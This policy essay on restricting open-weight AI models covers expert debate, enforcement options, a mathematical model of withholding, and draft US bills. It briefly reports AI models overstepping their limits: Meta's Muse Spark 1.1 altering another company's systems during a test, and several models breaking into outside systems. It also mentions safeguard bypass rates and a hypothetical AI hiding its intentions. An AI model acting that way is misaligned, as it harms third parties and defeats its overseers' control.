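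In early August the signatories got much of what they wanted. The unpublished federal framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This was partly because the framework relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and Chinese developers had little reason to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave Axios another reason: the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

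### Testing, banning or waiting

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to the letter on the night of 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought a ban on business use would not help, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

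Besides mandatory safety tests, Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. All three measures would suit Anthropic commercially, since it sells hosted models and they could slow its cheapest rivals. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that a crackdown on distillation would probably become a ban on Chinese models based on unproven accusations. Amodei disputed the letter's assumption that openness helps defenders more than attackers, and thought testing should settle the matter. He did not specify in his statement what should happen to a model that fails its tests. For an open-weight model, the legal process that Anthropic wanted for blocking unsafe releases would amount to a ban on that model, though not on open weights in general.

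Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks that safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same tests on that account.

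Developers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model is still not very dangerous, nobody needs to rely on the safeguards. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the objection that testing an open model is pointless if users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but a closed model's provider can notice and stop them.

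Much would depend on who wrote the tests. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would let any model that passes a neutral assessment into the American market, and notes that China already screens models before the public can use them. But another article in Just Security proposes standards that measure, among other things, a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and says that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Regulators could therefore use a test open to models from any country to exclude those from one country, whether or not those models would help an attacker.

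Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, preferred to wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but he does not think people worried about AI should campaign against them now. He argues that the public resists preparing for a disaster but reacts fiercely after a small one. He thinks criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments will then ban them well before the internet collapses. He expects the same pattern with biological attacks. Most such attacks have killed nobody, and he thinks AI will double an attacker's effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold, so a small attack should come first as a warning. He supports early action only where the first warning would come too late, as he believes it would with a superintelligent AI that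 hid its intentions.

Alexander himself raises the best objection to waiting, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while it would still do little harm. A late ban would also do nothing about the model that caused the alarm or equally capable ones already in circulation. Waiting is therefore safest if each release is only slightly more capable than the last and the government acts before the next one.

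His prediction was soon tested. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House select committee on China. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The US government did not respond with a ban. The breaches may have been too small or too distant to prompt one, but the lack of a ban suggests that the reaction Alexander predicts may require a worse disaster than he expects.

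### Where a ban could take effect

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, cited by Tech Policy Press, lists several forms an order against Chinese models could take, from a rule for government purchases or critical infrastructure to a national emergency order covering commercial transactions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, points where a rule can be effective because few actors pass through them. A model's files usually go from the developer to a hosting site, and from there to cloud companies, businesses and private users.

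The best way to control a model before publication is through its developer, provided the developer is American. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and might slow its next model, but Stout points out that the list does not stop Americans from downloading a model that is already public. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025 and still publishes its weights. The House committee reports that in September an American AI developer judged Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, consistent with the lag AISI estimated in July.

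The federal government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model. Most people would then no longer come across it, but a determined user could still get a copy. The order would also have to define which versions of the model it covered, and people have already made more than 200,000 modified versions of Qwen. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. A rule that covered only Moonshot's original files would be easy to evade, but extending it to every derivative could outlaw a good deal of American software. An emergency order would also face a legal problem, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

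Governments could probably restrict the largest models most effectively through cloud companies. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, though some could run the model much more slowly from cheaper memory. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped hosting Kimi K3 and refused to let customers run it on rented machines, most American users would lose practical access. The host-liability plan that officials dropped in 2025 might have had almost the same effect without being called a ban, since no cloud company could honestly guarantee that a model was secure. Neither measure would have much effect on someone who used a foreign cloud company or ran a smaller model on a laptop.

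Most businesses would obey a rule about which models they may use, because they have lawyers, auditors and something to lose. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) shows that the rule's wording would determine which companies it affected. Airbnb said that it used its few Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so banning those providers from offering the models would stop Airbnb from using them. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency, runs a heavily retrained version of the Chinese model Qwen on its own infrastructure. A rule for cloud companies would not cover it, and regulators would have to decide whether the retrained model still counted as Chinese.

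Private copies of a model are the hardest to control, because police would need a reason to search the computers they were on. The government could make possession a crime and occasionally prosecute someone, which might frighten hobbyists. None of the measures that Axios and Just Security listed in July would have done this. They targeted commercial use and trade with Chinese companies, so even the strictest would have been much milder than the ban on possessing sarin.

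### What laws against other illegal files achieved

Opponents of a ban often adapt the old slogan about guns, arguing that if AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have it. They also argue that nobody can ban a file. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad" would simply download the weights. MacCarthy answers that governments have banned guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images despite the same objection. He gives no figures. The gun comparison is weak because a working gun can't be downloaded and copied perfectly without limit, so the comparisons with illegal files are more useful.

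An American court order shut down Napster, then the best-known service for copying music, in 2001. Its users moved to other services, and illegal copying remained common for years. It eventually declined, probably mostly because legal streaming became cheap and convenient. If so, a ban on a dangerous open-weight model would work best on ordinary users when a legal model could do nearly the same job at a similar price.

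Governments have had more success, though far from complete, against child sexual abuse images. Most countries punish possession, and large platforms compare uploaded pictures with lists of known images, using methods that still work after small changes to a file. In 2023 technology companies sent the American clearing house more than 36 million reports of suspected abuse material. The images still circulate in private groups and on hidden sites, but few people come across them by accident, and no respectable company will knowingly host them. So governments can ban files in the sense of making them hard to find and risky to keep.

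Two differences limit what this shows about AI models. Abuse images have no lawful market, so a match is strong evidence of a crime, and governments that agree on little else cooperate against the people who share them. Companies usually run open-weight models for lawful purposes, such as answering customers' complaints. Removing only some of the copies also helps less with models. Each deleted copy of an abuse image spares the victim some harm, but a criminal group needs only one copy of a capable hacking model to attack a thousand companies.

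The first slogan is therefore wrong about casual offenders, who are numerous and easily discouraged, but roughly right about professional criminals and hostile states. A ban that deterred nine in ten would-be attackers would probably prevent less than nine-tenths of the damage, because the remaining tenth would include the most skilled. Such a ban could still be worthwhile against biological attacks, where much of the worry is about novices who could not succeed without help. It would be less useful against hacking, where organised groups already do much of the damage. Ordinary users would bear most of the burden in both cases.

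### Whether a ban would drive models out of sight

Some critics think a ban would do harm even if many people obeyed it. Gomes warned in April 2026 that restrictions would push users towards unsupervised channels. He expected employees to turn to unapproved tools, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers to go to providers outside Western rules. On employees, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that people in their organisations were using forbidden public AI tools.

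Gomes limits this prediction to restrictions that offer users no supervised alternative. He thinks that if governments paired a restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more people would stay where auditors could see them, except those deliberately avoiding oversight. He would prefer chip controls to any restriction, but they could not help soon because the chips people already own do not have them.

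MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and sees this as an advantage, because ordinary companies and users do not shop on the criminal parts of the internet. The Gartner survey is only limited evidence against his view, because an employee can open a forbidden chatbot in a browser in seconds, whereas installing a model the size of Kimi K3 takes money and skill. Small models are easier to run, since free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people use them on an ordinary computer.

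Gomes also assumes that someone can see how people use open models now. Cloud companies and hosting sites can see some of this use, since they can count users and respond to complaints, but nobody monitors copies on private machines. A ban would therefore reduce visibility mainly by pushing users from American clouds to foreign ones or to their own hardware. That loss of visibility could be considerable for businesses but is unlikely to matter much for attackers, who would avoid a monitored service anyway.

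Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere would build even more on Chinese ones, which it reports accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. A ban on American releases would probably have this effect, because the Chinese models already exist and are free. But this is an argument against restricting American developers alone. It is a weak objection to a test that applies to every model sold in the United States, and would be weaker still if China agreed to apply a similar one.

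### What was in force by December

The federal government had not banned Chinese or American open-weight models by the start of December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that no company had been put on the Entity List over distillation and that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on it. The newsletter described a narrower response consisting of limits on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences. For example, Anthropic had stopped users from editing their conversation history with Claude, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Stout had recommended this kind of remedy in July because model providers can notice mass copying long before a regulator can.

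Officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies by 20 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder idea, requiring American firms to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Reuters had found in September that the government itself was using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help the public search proposed regulations on a federal website. The House committee also published its report on 20 November, with recommendations under headings such as building an American alternative, knowing what is running, and imposing costs on illicit extraction.

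## A 2026 mathematical model of whom withholding a model delays

Supporters of restrictions usually assume that withholding a model slows attackers more than defenders, while opponents often assume the reverse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this question mathematically. The paper appeared in July, during the dispute over Kimi K3, and Commey revised it in October. Its equations can help identify which inputs matter, but they cannot settle whether a laboratory should publish a particular model, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

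### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful AI model into three groups. Capable adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminals, have the money and skill to get round a restriction. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman, develop their own model or wait for a foreign company to publish one. Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get, but would not go to much trouble for it. Defenders, including small utilities and open-source software maintainers, may have no comparable way round a restriction.

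A laboratory that already has the model chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first policy, it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. (Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembled the early-access step, but Anthropic does not publish its weights.) The laboratory can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none.

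Commey assumes that capable adversaries will strip out any safeguards, which therefore deter only opportunists and slightly hinder defenders. For illustration, he supposes that safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13 per cent. The first figure may be optimistic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. However, they were writing for Anthropic, a competitor, and a professional tester is more persistent than a casual user who gives up at the first refusal.

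### When restriction favours adversaries

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time until they find an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one on any given day doesn't depend on how long someone has already waited. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s per year, their average wait is 1/s years, and the chance that they still have none after t years is e^(−st). Defenders have their own rate, d. Commey's illustrative values are s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

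The next step is to add up the time each group spends with the capability. Commey gives later years less weight, so that a moment t years away counts for e^(−rt) as much as the present, where r is the discount rate. For adversaries, the total is the sum over all future moments of that weight multiplied by the chance that they have found a substitute, 1 − e^(−st):

1/r − 1/(r + s) = (1/r) × s/(s + r)

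Someone who had the model from the first day would get 1/r. Restriction therefore leaves adversaries with the fraction s/(s + r) of full access and defenders with d/(d + r). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, those fractions are 73 and 67 per cent. The adversaries' access advantage is the difference between the two totals:

(1/r) × [s/(s + r) − d/(d + r)]

The fraction s/(s + r) rises with s, so this difference is positive exactly when s is greater than d. Restriction therefore gives an access advantage to whichever side, adversaries or defenders, finds substitutes faster.

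Commey's best example of delayed defenders is Hugging Face, which struggled to get hosted models to analyse the July break-in, whereas OpenAI had set the attacking models to refuse less than usual. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case does not show how often defenders have this problem.

A ban on Chinese models could have a similar effect. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the hosted frontier on 3 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Defenders who obeyed the ban and needed to run a model on their own machines would fall nearly three months further behind, while criminals would keep using Kimi.

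### Why slow defenders do not justify release

The access advantage measures only how long each group has a capability, and publication would give the capability to everyone. Suppose a model's usefulness to adversaries is q and they find substitutes at rate s. Without publication, the chance that they would still have nothing after H years is e^(−sH), so publication adds q × e^(−sH) to what they could otherwise be expected to have by then. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so their s is close to zero and publication gives them almost all of q.

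Adversaries may also get more out of the same model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5 a year, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication has added 5 × e^(−2), or about 0.68, for adversaries and e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for defenders, so adversaries gain more from publication even though restriction had favoured them.

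In the simplest version of the equations, harm is proportional to capability. Withholding then prevents the fraction r/(s + r) of the harm that capable adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. At Commey's illustrative values, this fraction is 27 per cent. Publication is the better policy if the help it gives to defenders and ordinary users, minus opportunistic misuse and any irreversible losses, outweighs the harm that withholding prevents.

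The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less misuse withholding a model prevents, so publishing may be better if they find them fast enough. But if opportunists would do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of publishing, withholding is better however fast adversaries find substitutes. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding takes nothing away from that state and has to be justified by the other misuse it prevents.

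### The value of a head start

A defender-first period helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the period ends. Finding a flaw in some software is not enough, because someone still has to write a repair, test it and install it. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish this work and T the length of the period in years. The chance density for defenders finishing at time t is m × e^(−mt), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing at that time is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up from the start of the period to T gives the chance of protection in time:

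m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The first part is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

Commey works through a case with slow defenders and fast adversaries, where m = 0.5, s = 4 and the period lasts one year:

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11

With a year's head start, the defenders have only about a one-in-nine chance, and an unlimited head start would not noticeably improve it.

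Two more examples, which are not Commey's, use his illustrative value of m = 2.5 and again a period of one year. In the first, adversaries get a substitute after 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, so s = 12/5.5, or about 2.18. In the second, the substitute takes 20 years on average, as it might for a scarce material that only a large plant can make, so s = 0.05.

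| Case | Defenders' average time | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of protection within a year | Chance with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's example | 2 years | 3 months | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AI model | 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Scarce material | 4.8 months | 20 years | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The defenders in the last two cases are equally fast, so the difference comes entirely from how hard the substitute is to get. A second year of withholding would raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.97 for the scarce material, but only from 0.529 to 0.534 for the AI model. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance for the AI model to 0.70. If a rival model is about six months away, a government would gain more from helping hospitals and utilities install repairs than from extending the restriction. The 30 days of government testing in President Trump's June order would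 give a chance of only 0.17, even if defenders spent all of them deploying protection.

Enriched uranium does not fit this formula perfectly, because nobody can install a repair against an atomic bomb. Governments withhold uranium because the delay itself is useful. The fraction r/(s + r) measures that benefit better, and it leads to the same conclusion. At Commey's discount rate, withholding would prevent 88 per cent of the adversaries' harm if a substitute took 20 years, and 14 per cent if it took 5.5 months. His rate is high, since it counts harm a year away about 30 per cent less than the same harm today. At a rate of 0.05, the figures would be 50 and 2 per cent. A government that cared about next year's victims almost as much as this year's would see little value in a delay of a few months unless defenders used it.

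The lag between open-weight and hosted models is a rough stand-in for s. AISI compares the release dates of models that get similar test results, whereas s depends on when a particular adversary can use a substitute. Some adversaries would get one sooner than the lag suggests because they have other routes. Commey adds the rates of independent routes together. If adversaries could also steal or buy access in an average of one year, s would rise from 2.18 to 3.18 and the chance of protection would fall from 0.53 to 0.44.

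Other adversaries would be slower. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which many people who download the weights will not have. The lag is also uncertain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer estimate for a newer model, while AISI thinks its own tests probably understated what open-weight models could do.

### 2,048 combinations of assumptions

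Commey then used a computer to compare all four policies across 2,048 combinations of eleven uncertain inputs, spread evenly over ranges he had chosen. For each combination, the program calculated each policy's benefits minus its harms and recorded which policy scored highest. It could set the defender-first period to any length up to two years. In this version, harm rises more steeply the further adversaries pull ahead of defenders.

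Publication with safeguards won in 43.8 per cent of the combinations in the July version of the paper. A defender-first period won in 32.1 per cent, controlled access in 15.9 per cent and publication with minimal restrictions in 8.2 per cent. Each percentage is the share of Commey's chosen ranges in which a policy wins, not the probability that the policy is right, and the shares change a great deal when he changes the ranges. Controlled access won in 6.25 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 30.4 per cent when he widened them. Publication with minimal restrictions won in 0.6 per cent with the narrower ranges and 16.6 per cent with the wider ones.

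Within the main set of combinations, controlled access won in 25.7 per cent of the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 11.4 per cent of the quarter with the fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect. Controlled access won in 0.8 per cent of the quarter with the least misuse and 38.4 per cent of the quarter with the most. If Commey's ranges are anywhere near right, the case for control depends more on how many amateurs a release would tempt and enable than on how quickly hostile states catch up. Trials that measure how much models help novices would then be more useful to a government than another estimate of that lag. The October revision also varied the size of the ordinary benefits. These benefits and the irreversible losses affected the ranking as much as the adversaries' speed did.

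At Commey's central values, a defender-first period of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Adversaries would have a substitute after 1.05 years on average, but waiting longer still helped because it also postponed opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, which do not depend on what capable adversaries have found.

### Where the assumptions matter

The constant rates are convenient but unrealistic. With an average wait of 5.5 months, they imply a 17 per cent chance that adversaries find a substitute in the first month. If a substitute always took exactly 5.5 months, the defenders' chance in the AI example would be 0.68 instead of 0.53. But a constant rate also gives defenders a 5 per cent chance of finishing in the first week, and few organisations can find, repair and test anything important that fast. These errors push the defenders' chance in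 opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models defenders more realistically. In its game, an attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Giving both sides a better model at the same time produced more attacks and left defenders hardly any better off. Giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of runs, and for Mythos Preview the best head start was about 168 days.

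That result is more favourable to withholding than Commey's largely because adversaries in the game never find a substitute and stay one generation behind until the laboratory publishes. If a substitute took 5.5 months on average and could arrive at any time, the chance that none appeared within 168 days would be only 37 per cent. The estimates of how fast each side works are also weak, because they came from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

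Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real test. An open-weight model with similar abilities appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, close to the 168 days. Fasano and colleagues credit the project with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but only those that the software's owners had repaired would count in Commey's formula.

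Commey also treats the two sides' waiting times as independent, which is probably his most serious simplification. The most likely substitute for a hosted American model is an open-weight Chinese one, which defenders and adversaries can download on the same day. Such a release raises s and d together, so it can end a head start without giving adversaries any access advantage. It also reaches the opportunists, who Commey assumes have almost no other source, so an American company that published a similar model a week later would add less misuse than his figures imply.

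The equations treat access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are partial. AISI measured different lags for GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and on a long simulated attack, so one adversary with one substitute would need at least two values of s. Adversaries can also do some damage with a model that is almost good enough, which the formula counts as no access. Protection is partial too, because large companies with early access may repair their own systems quickly and leave a small water company as exposed as before.

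How Commey treats catastrophe matters most for comparing AI models with uranium or nerve agents. He enters irreversible losses as a single fixed loss, set at 0.38 for publication with safeguards in the arbitrary units of his central case. In that case, publication with safeguards beats controlled access by about 0.35, so controlled access would come out ahead if the fixed loss were above 0.73. The number people would enter depends on how they see the danger, from almost nothing if they thought it imaginary to a far larger number if they thought a release might contribute to a pandemic.

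The harm in the equations does not grow with the AI model's abilities or with how long its weights stay in circulation, although Commey suggests that a later version could link rare disasters to how long the weights remain available. A government deciding whether to treat an AI model like enriched uranium would have to estimate this harm before using the equations. In 1946 Congress could judge the damage a bomb would do from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no AI model has yet caused a disaster that would allow a similar estimate.

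## September–December 2026: draft American laws and the free-speech limits on them

Members of Congress began drafting laws on frontier models without waiting for a disaster. Over the summer of 2026 several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests, which convinced many campaigners that laws were needed. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the Senate's leaders together with organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They called the risks of the most advanced systems "catastrophic and plausibly existential". They wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

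Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that members could not agree and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Senate negotiators did have a draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harming others (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models. But it would also have overridden state AI laws. By early December members had put forward three other proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

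### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission to release one.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the draft laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put developers in higher tiers if they had spent more on AI over the previous three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July bill, notes that this version would have overridden new state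 laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version keeps stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would be a true licensing law, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing informal arrangement into law. Schiff explained his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he wrote that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and called the result a failure.

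The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger".

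| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models, which the July version defined as those trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests them | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal standard | Government approval | Government tests and binding standards |
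| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Sponsors | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI draft also goes furthest in regulating how AI is developed. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

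### How the proposals would affect open weights

Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the SAFE AI announcement mentions open weights. But an older bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defined "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so giving a model away would not have exempted its developer.

A law could stop open releases without mentioning them. Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model are equally good at hacking, and the government requires models to refuse 99 per cent of requests for attack code. The hosted model passes because its provider runs a filter. The open-weight model passes if testers use it as released, but fails if they first remove its safeguards, as any attacker would. Whoever writes the test procedure would therefore decide whether developers could still publish the weights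 of frontier models. Under the SAFE AI draft, an agency rather than Congress would write that procedure.

Approval before release, as in MONITOR, would suit open-weight models better than an emergency order, which could come after people had downloaded the weights. The SAFE AI draft's limits on growth would apply even earlier, during training. They are probably the only part of the three proposals that would work equally well whether or not the developer planned to release the weights.

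Liability could discourage publication more than any of these powers. A company that could not correct a fault in published weights might have to pay repeatedly for harm on computers it does not control. Fei-Fei Li made a similar complaint about California's SB 1047. But the SAFE AI draft concerns *unintended* actions, so a developer would presumably not be liable for the deliberate misuse that opponents of open weights usually cite, such as a criminal using a model to attack a bank.

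The July version of FRONTIER shows a further problem, with fine-tuning. Its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations covered the original training and any later substantial modification. If a start-up downloaded a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and used another 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The start-up might then be a frontier developer even though it had done less than a fifth of the training, while the company that published the original would not be one. The rule would prevent people from avoiding the threshold by building a frontier model in stages, but it would also put the duty on whoever crossed it.

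None of the three comes close to treating models like enriched uranium. MONITOR comes closest to requiring a licence, but only for releasing a model, not for possessing its weights. The SAFE AI draft is strongest on inspection. Its resident evaluators resemble the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps permanently at every American nuclear power station. Defining the covered models by a threshold such as 10²⁶ calculations partly serves the purpose of a list of controlled materials. The penalties announced for the SAFE AI Act are civil, whereas someone who unlawfully passes on plutonium can go to prison. As described, the proposals don't require anyone to account for copies and add no new border controls. They regulate developers much more than model weights, which may be sensible for hosted models but would do little about weights that have already left the developer's control.

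### Prospects of passage

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a formal sponsor from each party. Maloy argues that companies should show they have prepared properly before the most powerful systems go into wide use, and that states such as Utah should be free to add their own rules. Her support does not mean that many other Republicans will follow. The administration objects to licensing partly because it fears that the biggest laboratories would shape the rules in their own favour, a concern David Sacks expressed before the June order.

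Anthropic gave some substance to that fear in October by drafting a bill itself. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. He also expects the outcome to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The full draft is not public. "Imminent" would be especially hard to apply to an open-weight model, because the harm might come a year after publication, when nobody could recall the weights.

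Supporters of open weights want protection from new liability instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models, arguing that Chinese laboratories already supply the world's default ones. Such an exemption might win votes for one of the bills, but the bill would then not cover the models that are hardest to control after release.

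Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help. Trump could still veto a bill, though, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He may be less opposed than he was in September. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, one of the requests in the September letter.

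Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the emergency power would be available almost at once. Even if Trump signed it as early as June 2027, its standards would not begin until December 2028. If open-weight models kept trailing hosted ones by the lag AISI measured in 2026, they would match today's best hosted models at hacking well over a year before then.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

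Any of these laws would probably end up in court. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, so judges would decide whether publishing a model's weights is speech. In the *Bernstein* and *Junger* encryption cases, appeals judges protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read three trillion weights that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that restricting their transmission would regulate what they do.

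Another article in Lawfare defends the opposite view, while admitting that it is contestable. It argues that because developers make language models out of human expression, the models have a good claim to be "pure speech" and to receive the strongest protection. This argument seems too broad, since a statistical table made by compressing a library would not be an essay. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated even the sale of pharmacies' records of doctors' prescriptions as speech, on the principle that creating and sharing information is speech. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check her results has at least as good a claim to protection.

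Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that a model's answers do not get full First Amendment protection because there is no protected speech without a protected speaker. They may get some protection because people use models to speak and learn, and the First Amendment also limits how far the government can restrict tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. A ban on open-weight models would take such a tool away from people who use it to write.

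Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing law regardless. This is good advice, because a law without those protections would probably fail if a court decided that weights were speech. If the court decided otherwise, the protections would only have made the licence fairer.

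### A licence before release

If publishing weights is speech, MONITOR's approval requirement would be a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*, because nobody could publish until an official agreed. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication, since the delay silences the publisher even when the official turns out to be wrong. FRONTIER would be easier to defend as long as developers could publish without waiting for permission. An order blocking a particular release would still be a prior restraint, but the government would have to give a reason for stopping that model.

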